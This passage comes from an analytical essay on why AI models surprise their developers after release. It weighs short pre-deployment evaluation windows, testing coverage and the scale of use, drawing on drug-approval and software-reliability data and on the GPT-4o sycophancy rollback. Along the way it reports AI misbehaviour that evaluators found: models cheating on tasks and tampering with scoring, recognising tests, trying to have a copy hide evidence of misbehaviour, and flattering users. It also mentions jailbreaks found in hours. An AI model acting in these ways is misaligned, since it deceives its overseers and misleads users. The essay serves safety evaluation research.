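None of the stated testing windows for models after GPT-4 reaches 20 weekdays. GPT-5 comes closest. METR received a first version on July 10, 2025, four weeks before the release, and shared preliminary results on August 1. If its access continued until release day, it had 20 weekdays. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) gives the longest continuous access for an outside evaluator as more than two weeks and at most three, apparently for the same model.

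The table is better evidence that outside testing is short than that it keeps getting shorter. GPT-4's six months went to a broad group of recruited experts, while most of the later windows went to specialist organizations running particular tests. Some of those organizations had previously gone without access. METR tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 in the first half of 2023 but then seemed to have no special access for a time, according to *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*. It later had three weeks with GPT-5, up from one week with GPT-4.5. Many developers don't disclose how long testing lasted, so the models in the table may not be typical.

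### What testers can do in a week

SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 over eight days. It ran several automated tests of biological knowledge and had an AI agent attempt laboratory planning tasks. Three of its scientists, with 36 years of laboratory experience between them, also spent a total of about 22 hours talking to the model.

Among other things, SecureBio found that the model sometimes declined a risky request, offered a safer alternative, and then included much of what it had just refused to provide. A program that counted refusals could have scored these answers as safe. But SecureBio did not systematically test whether determined users could get around the model's safeguards, and said it was therefore uncertain how well those safeguards would hold up.

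Charnock and colleagues write that, in general, evaluators with three weeks or less can use standard prompts and public tests to find obvious vulnerabilities, but usually lack time to design new tests, adapt old ones to the model or repeat tests that failed for technical reasons. METR said that it had tried only simple *scaffolds* in its work on o3, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps, and that more effort would probably have produced higher scores. Briefly's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quotes the statement. METR could not confidently put an upper limit on what the earlier model o1-preview could do.

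Preparation makes a short window worse than its length suggests. Suppose evaluators need s days to get their tests working on a new model, and that afterwards they are equally likely to discover a certain fault on any day, taking τ days on average. Their chance of finding it in a window of T days is

1 − e^(−(T − s)/τ).

If τ is 60 days, in line with the GPT-4 anecdote, and preparation takes five days, a one-week window gives a 3 percent chance of finding the fault. Four weeks gives 32 percent and six months gives 95 percent. Going from one week to four makes success about ten times as likely because preparation takes up most of a single week. These inputs are guesses, and an easier fault would need far less time, but the effect of preparation does not depend on the exact numbers.

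### What testers lack besides time

Evaluators often test a *checkpoint*, a version of the model saved before its training or safeguards are finished. METR tested an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5, and OpenAI said that SecureBio's checkpoints of GPT-5.5 differed slightly from the model released to the public. OpenAI has said that its checkpoints are nearly identical to the final models, but a former member of its technical staff, quoted by Outsource Accelerator, called it "bad practice" to release a different model from the one evaluated.

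Experts at the UK institute took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, one that works on many different harmful requests. OpenAI changed its safeguards and said its own outside red-teaming campaigns confirmed that the launch configuration blocked all the verified serious cyber jailbreaks. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute could not properly test that configuration. The new safeguards may have worked, but a fix can have faults of its own, and the testers who found the original flaw could not properly check for them.

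Giving evaluators more time partly conflicts with giving them a model close to the final version. Charnock and colleagues point out that a model may change significantly over 20 business days, so evaluators who start early enough to be thorough may finish with results about an outdated version. A developer could avoid this by freezing the model for a month before release, but the delay would put it at a disadvantage when competitors are releasing too.

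Many recent models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, but developers usually show users only a summary. The full text can reveal that a model is cheating or deliberately doing badly. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that using AI to review GPT-5's reasoning exposed many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that several organizations had access to GPT-5's full reasoning.

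Evaluators rarely get to examine a model's internal workings. Charnock and colleagues call access to inputs and outputs alone "black-box", partial access to internal computations "grey-box" and full access "white-box". They propose matching access to the release, from black-box for a minor update to white-box for a major jump in ability. Apollo Research (2026) argues that evaluators need white-box access because a model may recognize a test ("evaluation awareness") without mentioning it in its written reasoning. This argument overlaps with the opacity view, though the tools for using such access are still unreliable.

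Outside testers usually don't know what the developer trained a model on, what earlier tests found or what happened when employees used it. Knowing this would help them decide where to look. For instance, a tester who knew that OpenAI was rewarding playful metaphors would have had more reason to check for strange ones.

METR had unusually good information about GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in June 2026. OpenAI told METR about incidents inside the company, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehavior. METR (2026) was reassured that OpenAI had caught such behavior. But if a future model showed less of it, METR would worry that the model had learned to avoid detection. METR says a traditional pre-release evaluation cannot determine whether this had happened without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

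Companies have reason to restrict access, since testers could leak trade secrets or ways around the safeguards, and supervising them takes staff time. *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*, an article in Compare the Cloud, describes a study in which the Royal United Services Institute, a British defense think tank, warns that giving evaluators access creates its own security risks. Charnock and colleagues think that companies can manage most of these risks with methods that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts and supervised reading rooms.

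Models quickly outgrow old tests, and replacements are expensive. Canal, an evaluator, told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026) that responsibly testing models' ability to exploit unpublished software flaws would mean buying information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, with his team bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Some tests are beyond almost everyone outside the large companies. When OpenAI fine-tuned its downloadable gpt-oss model to see how dangerous an attacker could make it, it asked outsiders to review its methods because few of them had the equipment and expertise to repeat the work.

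Apollo Research faced several of these shortages at once with Claude Opus 4.6. It received one checkpoint on January 24, 2026 and another on January 26, ahead of the release on February 5. According to the system card that miclchen quotes, Apollo expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop, and decided not to give a formal assessment. Ordinary tests of the model's conduct would have been hard to interpret, because the model could often tell evaluations from real use even when it did not say so, according to Anthropic's card as quoted in *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2 Frontier Alignment*.

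Apollo's refusal is good evidence for the thin-testing view, because specialists judged that the available time was too short for a result worth publishing. It doesn't show that they would have found anything with more time. A few extra days probably wouldn't have been enough, since Apollo needed to develop new experiments. Its head, Marius Hobbhahn, wants outside testing to happen during training instead of just before release, mainly because he no longer considers public release the important barrier to harm. Earlier testing would also give evaluators time to prepare.

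### More hours on the wrong tests

A tester who repeats an unsuitable test for a year will learn very little from it. In the formula above, τ is infinite in this case, so the chance of discovery stays at zero however long the window is. Critics of the thin-testing view can say that surprises are by definition things the developer did not think to test, and that extra time would mostly go into more of the same tests.

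METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol gives this objection some force. METR had the final checkpoint, a second version with fewer restrictions, and the model's full reasoning. It set out to measure the model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with 50 percent reliability. But the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The result depended on how METR counted these attempts:

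| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Outside the range where the tests are reliable |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. Running the same tasks for another month would have narrowed the statistical uncertainty but would not have settled what to count as success. METR lacked tasks that the model could not cheat on.

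Evaluators can use extra time for more than repeating tests, so the objection is too strong if it assumes otherwise. They can read transcripts, follow up odd results and write better tests, which is how people find things they weren't looking for. METR's tests of o3 were meant to measure ability, but in 15 days METR also found that the model had tampered with the scoring of one task in 5 of 24 attempts. OpenAI reported this in the model's system card, so it was no longer a surprise when users saw similar behavior.

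The speed of some discoveries suggests that testers could find more with more time. If experts find a universal jailbreak in six hours, they are unlikely to have found every serious one by the end of the week. Evaluators could make this argument more precise by publishing the date of each discovery in a testing period. If testers were still finding new problems at a steady rate on the last day, the developer stopped too early. A long stretch without new findings would suggest that more of the same testing would find little.

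A bigger weakness of the evidence is that it mainly concerns one kind of testing. Outside evaluators look for dangerous abilities and deception, while several of the best-documented surprises are habits in ordinary conversation. Nobody at SecureBio or METR was assigned to look for the goblin habit, so giving them 20 business days instead of 7 would have helped little unless someone had happened to notice it. Catching such habits depends on how long a developer's own staff spend reading ordinary conversations, which companies seldom disclose.

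Extra time also doesn't help when a company disregards what its testers say, as OpenAI did when expert testers raised doubts about its GPT-4o update. And for behaviors that occur often, a developer might learn more from a day of deployment simulation than outside experts could in a month. Both points are consistent with the thin-testing view, which is about poor coverage as well as short testing periods, but they mean that giving evaluators more time would only partly solve the problem.

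### Evidence from drug approval

No published study appears to link how long testers had access to an AI model before release with later surprises. Medicine has better records. A 1992 US law let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charge drug companies fees, and in return the agency accepted deadlines for deciding on new drugs. Approvals began to cluster just before the deadlines, which let researchers compare those drugs with drugs approved at other times.

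Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) did this in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*. They looked at drugs that the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline:

| Later problem | Odds compared with drugs approved at other times | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 times | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| New "black-box" warning, the most serious kind on a US drug label | 4.4 times | 1.2 to 20.5 |
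| Manufacturer discontinued at least one dosage form | 3.3 times | 1.5 to 7.5 |

The intervals are very wide because serious problems are rare, so the true effect could be small or enormous. FDA staff also disputed the analysis in a letter to the journal.

In *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017) followed a later group of 222 drugs and biological treatments, approved by the FDA from 2001 to 2010, for a median of 11.7 years. They found 123 withdrawals, new black-box warnings and official safety communications, affecting 71 of the products (32 percent). Products approved close to a deadline had 1.9 times the event rate of other products (confidence interval 1.19 to 3.05). This estimate is smaller than the earlier study's but more precise.

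These results fit the idea that hurrying a decision lets problems through. However, Downing and colleagues also found that products with reviews shorter than 200 days had fewer than half as many events as the others (a ratio of 0.46, with an interval of 0.24 to 0.87), the opposite of what one would expect if short reviews were dangerous in themselves. Perhaps the FDA approves drugs quickly when the evidence is clear, and problems arise when reviewers still have doubts at the deadline. For AI, that would make a fixed launch date more worrying than a short testing window. Ten days might be enough for a minor update if the developer is willing to delay the release when something looks wrong.

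The comparison with AI has serious limits. FDA reviewers mostly assess trials that companies have already completed, so a deadline shortens the time for analyzing evidence but not for collecting it. AI evaluators collect and analyze their evidence in the same few days. Neither study assigned drugs to deadlines at random, and the drugs that take reviewers up to the deadline may be the riskier ones. A safety warning is also a more definite event than a surprise about a chatbot, which may go unnoticed unless a journalist takes an interest.

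The same data can also count against the thin-testing view. New drugs usually go through years of human trials, far more testing than any language model gets, yet about a third of them had a new safety event after approval. The first event came a median of 4.2 years after approval. Some harms were probably too rare or too slow to appear in trials, which suggests that even extensive testing of models would leave many surprises until after release.

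A similar study of AI would need each model's access window and a consistent count of its later surprises, and it would have to adjust for how widely people used the model and how new its abilities were. Popular models would otherwise look worse because more people were examining them. Developers might also give evaluators longer with the models that worry them most, which could make long windows seem to cause surprises. Downing and colleagues had 222 products and more than a decade of official records, while the published access windows for AI cover perhaps a dozen models, and nobody keeps an official count of surprises.

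## The view that scale alone guarantees surprises

People who hold the scale view think language models surprise their developers after release because far more people are using them, much as some drug harms appear only after approval, when many more people take the drug. A popular model has more conversations in a day than its testers could read in years, so surprises would continue even if developers tested for months and understood their models' circuits.

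The argument is mostly arithmetic, and it applies to any product with rare faults and many users. Engineers had worked it out for aircraft software by the early 1990s. It shows that rare failures will happen, but not that they will surprise developers, who can sometimes forecast failures they have never seen.

### What a clean test can rule out

Suppose every conversation has the same chance p of showing a certain behavior, independently of the others. The chance that none of n conversations shows it is then (1 − p)ⁿ, and the formula that Jones and colleagues use for the chance of seeing it at least once simplifies to

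1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a behavior occurs in one in a million conversations, a test of 10,000 conversations has about a 1 percent chance of showing it. After release, at 100 million conversations a day, it would happen about 100 times a day.

Developers have usually seen no failures in n conversations and want to know how high the failure rate p could still be. The usual approach is to find the value of p at which n conversations would produce no failures only 5 percent of the time, by solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. This 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is known as the *rule of three*.

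| Conversations tested, all clean | Upper bound on the failure rate | Cases a day at that rate, with 100 million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 300 |
| 300 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 |

A clean run of 10,000 conversations is thus compatible with 30,000 failures a day or with none, because the bound is the highest failure rate the test leaves plausible, not an estimate of the actual rate. As the last row illustrates, to show that a failure happens less than once a day, a developer needs a clean test about three times as large as a day's traffic, however large that traffic is.

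Even these figures hold only if the developer recognizes every failure in the transcripts. If the people or software reading them catch only half of the failures, the bound doubles to 6/n.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar result by another route. They considered an observer who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for a time t₀ without failing. For this observer, the chance that it will run for a further time t without failing is

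t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After a clean run, there is therefore only an even chance that another run of the same length will be clean. If the same formula holds for conversations, then after 10,000 clean ones there is about a 1 percent chance that the next million will all be clean.

An observer can be more confident in a program than testing alone would justify, but only with a very good reason to trust it beforehand. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of someone who needs even odds that a program will run for a million hours but can test it for only a thousand. That person essentially has to believe before testing that the program will run that long. That belief could come from understanding how the program works or from long experience with similar programs. Developers of language models have little of either, so opacity makes the problem of scale worse.

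### Rare faults in software that people can read

The best evidence that scale matters even without opacity comes from IBM. Ed Adams examined several years of failure reports for nine of the company's most widely used products, and traced each failure to its cause. He published the results in 1984. Cobb and Mills (1990), in *Engineering Software Under Statistical Quality-Control*, reproduce his figures, which sort the faults by how often an average user would run into each one:

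| Average time in use before a fault causes a failure | Share of all faults | Share of the failures users see |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 years | 33.4% | 0.8% |
| 1,580 years | 28.2% | 2.1% |
| 500 years | 18.7% | 4.4% |
| 158 years | 10.6% | 7.9% |
| 50 years | 5.2% | 12.3% |
| 15.8 years | 2.5% | 18.7% |
| 5 years | 1.0% | 23.7% |
| 1.58 years | 0.4% | 30.0% |

A third of the faults would each affect a single user about once in 5,000 years. No tester could wait that long, but 5,000 customers running the program would together encounter each of these faults about once a year. The pattern was very similar in all nine products. IBM's programmers could read every line of the code, so the problem was not opacity of the kind found in language models.

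The right-hand column supports a different explanation, thin testing. The two most frequent kinds of fault made up only 1.4 percent of all faults but caused 53.7 percent of the failures that users saw. A test that imitated ordinary use would probably have found them. Scale therefore accounts for most of the distinct faults in Adams's data, but better testing could have caught the faults that caused most of the failures.

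Cobb and Mills concluded that testers should choose inputs in proportion to how often users enter them. They compared this with coverage testing, which tries to exercise every path through a program and is as likely to find a rare fault as a common one. They calculated from Adams's figures that each fix from imitating users would lengthen the average time between failures about 21 times as much as a fix from coverage testing. They were promoting their own method of developing software, but their reasoning also applies to language models. By that reasoning, deployment simulation is better than a long list of unusual prompts for reducing the number of failures users see. The unusual prompts may matter more for a behavior so harmful that even one case is unacceptable.

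Aircraft software has to meet a standard of that kind. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a system allowed only a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for about 10 billion hours, or 1.1 million years, on average before failing. Testers who ran 10,000 copies at once would still expect to wait 114 years for a single failure.

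Butler and Finelli then asked whether testers could save time by fixing faults as they appeared and extrapolating from the improvement. They used data from an experiment with six programs. In one of them, the chance of failure on each input fell from 98 percent after the first repair to less than 0.1 percent after the sixth. If this trend continued, the program would meet the aircraft standard after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years.

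Successive repairs improve reliability less and less because the most frequent faults tend to appear first. Littlewood and Strigini show this slowdown at much lower levels of reliability, using figures from a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

A repair can also introduce a new fault. Adams found that most of the failures he traced came from earlier attempts to fix something else. Littlewood and Strigini point out that only another long run without failures can restore confidence after a repair. Repairs are a particular problem for language models because retraining a model to remove one habit changes weights that also affect its other behavior, so test results for the old version may not hold for the new one.

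Programmers can reason about what readable code will do on inputs nobody has tried, an option they lack with language models. Cobb and Mills describe the software for IBM's Wheelwriter typewriter, about 63,000 lines long, which its developers checked by logical argument and inspection. In more than six years of use by millions of people, nobody had reported a software failure. Some users may have met faults without reporting them, and a typewriter does far fewer things than a chatbot, but the case still counts against the claim that scale alone guarantees surprises. A large number of users can expose only faults that exist, and the developers' understanding of the program seems to have helped them remove faults.

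Littlewood and Strigini were more cautious about proof. A proof applies to a formal description of a program and its surroundings, and the description may leave out something that matters in the real world. They thought proofs might eventually give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but in 1993 they knew of no problem for which proofs already did.

Scale comes closer to guaranteeing surprises with language models. A model normally chooses each piece of text at random from weighted options, so almost any output has some chance of appearing. Jones and colleagues found that even a prompt that a model nearly always refuses may produce useful instructions if someone sends it enough times. With enough users, some of these very unlikely outputs will occur.

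Faster computers have made some of the old testing times more manageable. When Littlewood and Strigini returned to their argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they wrote that engineers could now run very extensive tests in simulation. The doubts are then about whether the simulation is accurate and whether the program that judges the results is correct. Developers who replay millions of conversations with a new model also doubt whether their automated graders are right.

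### Test miles for driverless cars

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a policy research organization, applied this arithmetic to cars in *Driving to Safety*. Their benchmark was the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a company would need to drive its driverless cars 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that they are no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

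Real cars will be involved in some deaths, and measuring their death rate takes far more driving than putting a limit on it. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a company would need to observe about 96 deaths to estimate the rate to within 20 percent. At the death rate of human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Similarly, developers of language models can expect to see a one-in-a-million behavior once in a million conversations, but they need about 96 million conversations to estimate its frequency to within 20 percent.

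Testing for more common events takes far fewer miles. Americans report 77 injuries from crashes per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without an injury would show that driverless cars injure people no more often than human drivers do. Kalra and Paddock conclude that road testing can settle the question for injuries and crashes, at least if the cars perform perfectly, but not for deaths. They recommend other ways to demonstrate safety, and regulations that can change as evidence from actual use comes in.

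Their calculation treats the car as a complete unknown. A contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* objects that nobody would develop a car without taking many precautions first, and thinks it more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to the confidence people already have. The contributor also says, however, that some companies claim great levels of safety on seriously inadequate evidence. For a language model, a developer could point to safety training and to the record of earlier models. How much confidence these justify depends on how well safety training works on unfamiliar inputs, which is hard to establish without more tests or a better understanding of the model.

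### Forecasting rare failures from small tests

The rule of three uses very little of what testers could learn, because it records only whether each conversation went wrong. A prompt that fails once in 100 attempts and one that fails once in a billion will both usually look safe when tried once. Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, showed that testers can tell such prompts apart by measuring each one's elicitation probability, which is the chance that it produces a failure. Testers can then use the prompts most likely to fail to forecast what a much larger set would contain.

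The method has four steps:

1. **Measure.** Testers take a sample of a few hundred prompts, or about a thousand, and measure each one's elicitation probability p. They can have the model answer the prompt many times and count the failures. If they care about one exact piece of text, they can compute its probability directly, which is much faster.
2. **Transform.** They convert each p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p). This puts very small probabilities on a more convenient scale. With natural logarithms, one in a million becomes about −2.6, one in a hundred −1.5 and one in two 0.4.
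3. **Fit a line.** They take the ten highest scores and note what share S of the prompts score at least that high. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, gives reason to expect that log S falls in a roughly straight line as the score rises: log S = aψ + b. An ordinary least-squares fit supplies a and b.
4. **Extrapolate.** Among n prompts, the worst should have roughly the score that only one prompt in n reaches. Setting S to 1/n gives ψ = −(log n + b)/a, and reversing the transformation gives the forecast probability, p = e^(−e^(−ψ)).

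Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −log p by the same factor. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts produces a behavior once in 10,000 attempts, and the worst of 1,000 produces it once in 1,000. The probability has risen from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³, so the exponent has shrunk to three quarters of its size. If the line holds, the exponent will be −2.25 for 10,000 prompts and about −1.69 for 100,000. The worst of 100,000 prompts would then produce the behavior about once in 49 attempts, although the testers had seen no rate higher than once in 1,000.

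Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for dangerous information about 10 chemicals and 9 biological topics. For each, they had a model write 100,000 prompts meant to draw out the information, and removed any that already contained the key word of the answer. They then used sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability in separate sets of 10,000 to 90,000. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. In most of these tests, they measured the probability of the model producing one specific harmful sentence, because that probability is quick to compute.

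They compared the method with a simpler baseline that assumes −log p follows a log-normal distribution. This amounts to fitting a bell curve to all the scores, so ordinary prompts influence the forecast as much as the worst ones do.

| Forecasts of the worst prompt | Line through the ten highest scores | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

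Forecasts from the line were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, and 86 percent when extrapolating from 900 prompts to 90,000. The method also overestimated the danger more often than it underestimated it, which is the safer mistake.

But its average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If 72 percent of the same forecasts were within a factor of ten, the others must have missed by an average of at least 3.5 powers of ten, or more than 3,000 times. These ratios exaggerate the problem, because most of the probabilities were tiny and the average absolute error was under 0.02. Still, a developer who makes a single forecast can't tell whether it is one of the bad ones.

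The line beat the baseline by a wider margin when Jones and colleagues forecast the share of especially dangerous prompts, meaning those whose chance of producing the answer's key word exceeded a set threshold. Its forecasts were off by a factor of about 6 or 7, while the baseline's were off by a factor of thousands.

In a smaller experiment that came closer to real misuse, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for the key word. In some cases no test prompt succeeded more than half the time, but a prompt in the larger set did. The method predicted this 75 percent of the time.

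Jones and colleagues also tried the method on behavior that does not depend on a hostile user. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet many different *system prompts*, the standing instructions a business gives a model to set it up for its own purposes, and asked it multiple-choice questions, such as whether it would accept a temporary shutdown. The method's forecasts of the model's highest probability of choosing the bad answer were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. But the two methods did about equally well when the researchers combined sets of ten questions into one measure. A model's answers to multiple-choice questions may also differ from what it does in a real task.

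All of these forecasts assume that prompts in testing and in use come from the same distribution. Developers can approximate this by sampling past conversations, but people change what they ask as models improve, and attackers adapt to what works. The experiments also extrapolated by a factor of at most 1,000, while going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion conversations would require a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues expect the line to hold that far, but testing it would have been too expensive.

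To the extent that the method works, it weakens the argument from scale. A developer who forecasts ten cases a day and releases the model anyway should not be surprised when they occur. Rare failures are then a known risk that the developer can reduce or monitor.

However, someone has to name a behavior before measuring its elicitation probability. The method therefore suits dangers that developers already worry about, such as instructions for making weapons, but it would not have helped OpenAI anticipate the goblins.

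### Safety and the context of use

Scale also changes where people use a model. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that safety depends on the context in which a model is used, not only on the model itself. For example, an email asking an employee to reset a password could be part of a security exercise or a fraud. The text may be identical in both cases, and the model may have no information that distinguishes them. More tests of the model alone would not settle whether the email is safe.

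Conventional software has the same difficulty. Littlewood and Strigini write that the "reliability" of a program always means its reliability in a particular environment, and that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. When they wrote, engineers could not use tests in one environment to calculate how reliable a program would be in another, and they didn't know which features of the environments to compare.

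The experiment with system prompts gives some support to this view. Jones and colleagues chose that design because each new set of instructions may make a bad choice more likely. Businesses write such instructions after release, for purposes the developer may never have considered. Connecting a model to tools also changes its context, as Andrew White's test of GPT-4 showed.

The range of contexts in which a model is used differs from the volume of use, though the two tend to grow together. One customer with an unusual application can expose a problem that a hundred million ordinary conversations would not. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the businesses that build on a model are often better placed to find such problems than the company that trained it.

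Their view applies better to misuse and harm than to habits. A model that keeps mentioning goblins does so for students and programmers alike, so a developer can observe the habit without knowing who will use the model. Whether the habit matters does depend on context, since mentioning a goblin is harmless in a bedtime story but not in a legal contract.

### Common behavior and unusual users

Scale cannot explain why developers missed behavior that happens often. Testers need about 3/p conversations to have a 95 percent chance of seeing a behavior that occurs at rate p. For a behavior that appears in one conversation in a hundred, that is 300 conversations, which a few people could read in a week. Even GPT-5.1's calculator hacking, if it was as common as OpenAI later measured in GPT-5.4, would probably have shown up in about 8,600 ordinary conversation turns. If testers miss something this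 frequent, either their prompts were unlike ordinary use or nobody recognized what they were seeing, and both are failures of testing.

A study of ordinary software also suggests that some faults reach users because testers neglected part of the product. Fenton and Neil (1999), in *Software metrics*, describe data from two releases of a large commercial system with hundreds of modules. Almost all the faults that testers found were in modules that later gave users hardly any trouble. Fenton and Neil had no record of how much testing each module received, but they suggest that testers had examined those modules thoroughly and the others poorly.

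People who hold the scale view can reply that a model's users are varied as well as numerous. Users write in many languages, paste in strange documents and keep conversations going for weeks, sometimes during a mental-health crisis. A behavior that is rare overall can be common in one of these situations.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 20 percent of conversations of a certain kind, and one conversation in 100,000 is of that kind. The overall rate of misbehavior is two in a million. A random sample of 10,000 conversations has only a 2 percent chance of including a case, and testers would need about 1.5 million to be reasonably sure of seeing one. A tester who thought of the situation and tried it would need only 14. Such a case supports the thin testing explanation if a competent tester would have thought of the situation, and the scale explanation if not.

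Users also learn from each other, but the formulas treat conversations as independent. Someone who finds a prompt that makes a model misbehave can post it online, and thousands of people may try it the same day. A failure that occurred in one in a million conversations at release can become common within hours, without any change in the model.

The reply is most convincing when it concerns the total number of possible surprises. If a model had 1,000 faults, each appearing in one conversation in a million, a random test of 10,000 conversations would reveal about 10 of them. Even if the developer repaired those 10 perfectly, users would meet nearly all of the other 990 on a first day of 100 million conversations. An imaginative tester might have found any one of those 990, so thin testing could fairly explain each individual surprise. But no team could have thought of them all, so better testing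 would make surprises less frequent without ending them.

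## Did anyone see the problem before release?

Opacity, thin testing and scale could each keep a developer from seeing a behavior before release. If testers had already noticed it, neither opacity nor scale kept it hidden. So for any documented surprise, it matters what people at the company knew and when.

The public record is fairly good for two cases: the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released in April 2025 and withdrew within days, and the chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in February 2023.

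### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on April 24 and 25, 2025. Users immediately complained that the chatbot had become *sycophantic*, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, describes a user who mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Sycophancy can also confirm mistaken beliefs about health or money (Fortune, 2025), and OpenAI acknowledged that the new model fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

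By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's detailed account of what had gone wrong, published on May 2, is the main primary source for the case.

OpenAI's practice was to test many small training changes separately and then combine them in one model. This time the changes included better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably made the sycophancy worse because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

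An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal takes 2 points off a flattering answer, and each of three changes adds 0.8. Flattery still loses 1.2 points with any one change, so training discourages it, but it gains 0.4 points with all three, so training encourages it. Testing each change alone would not reveal the reversal. OpenAI's changes were not all reward signals, and it did not publish the weights it gave them, so the actual interaction may have been more complicated.

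OpenAI tested the combined model. It generally did well on the company's test sets, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that this version, known inside the company as HH, stood out among a handful of candidates. Four employees told them that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

Some expert testers said before launch that the model felt slightly off. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's written rules for its models discouraged it and staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back a model with good test scores because of the testers' subjective impressions. It released the model and later called that decision "the wrong call".

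### How specific the warning was

Accounts differ on what the testers said. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, though some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

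Both accounts could be true if the team discussed the problem on Slack but never recorded it as a test result. They still make the decision look different, since a vague feeling is easier to dismiss than a correctly named fault. OpenAI's admission that it overrode some kind of concern is strong evidence that it did, because the company had no reason to invent something that made it look careless. Neither the messages nor the testers' notes are public, so the claim that testers had identified the fault depends on employees' recollections.

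Some retellings also add details. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article in an AI newsletter, says that testers "had been told" to focus on tone and style. OpenAI wrote only that some testers were more concerned about tone and style, and those testers may have chosen that focus themselves.

Earlier, in March 2025, chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the New York Times that this put the new behavior "on our radar". The emails came before HH had any users, but they gave the company a reason to check the next update for excessive validation.

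OpenAI also tolerated some sycophancy after it knew about the problem. The version it restored, called GG, dated from late March, and Altman had complained publicly that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI chose GG because going back further would have meant losing improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

### What would have stopped the update

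The opacity view plausibly explains this case. OpenAI did not predict how its changes would act together, and a week after the launch it could offer only an "early assessment" that each "may have played a part". In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first and simpler explanation, the company had said that it focused too much on short-term feedback. Employees who investigated told the New York Times that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. These explanations are compatible, but none covers how much each change contributed.

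A better theory of training might have let OpenAI predict how the combined rewards would affect the model. But the company could have noticed the sycophancy without predicting it, and some testers apparently did.

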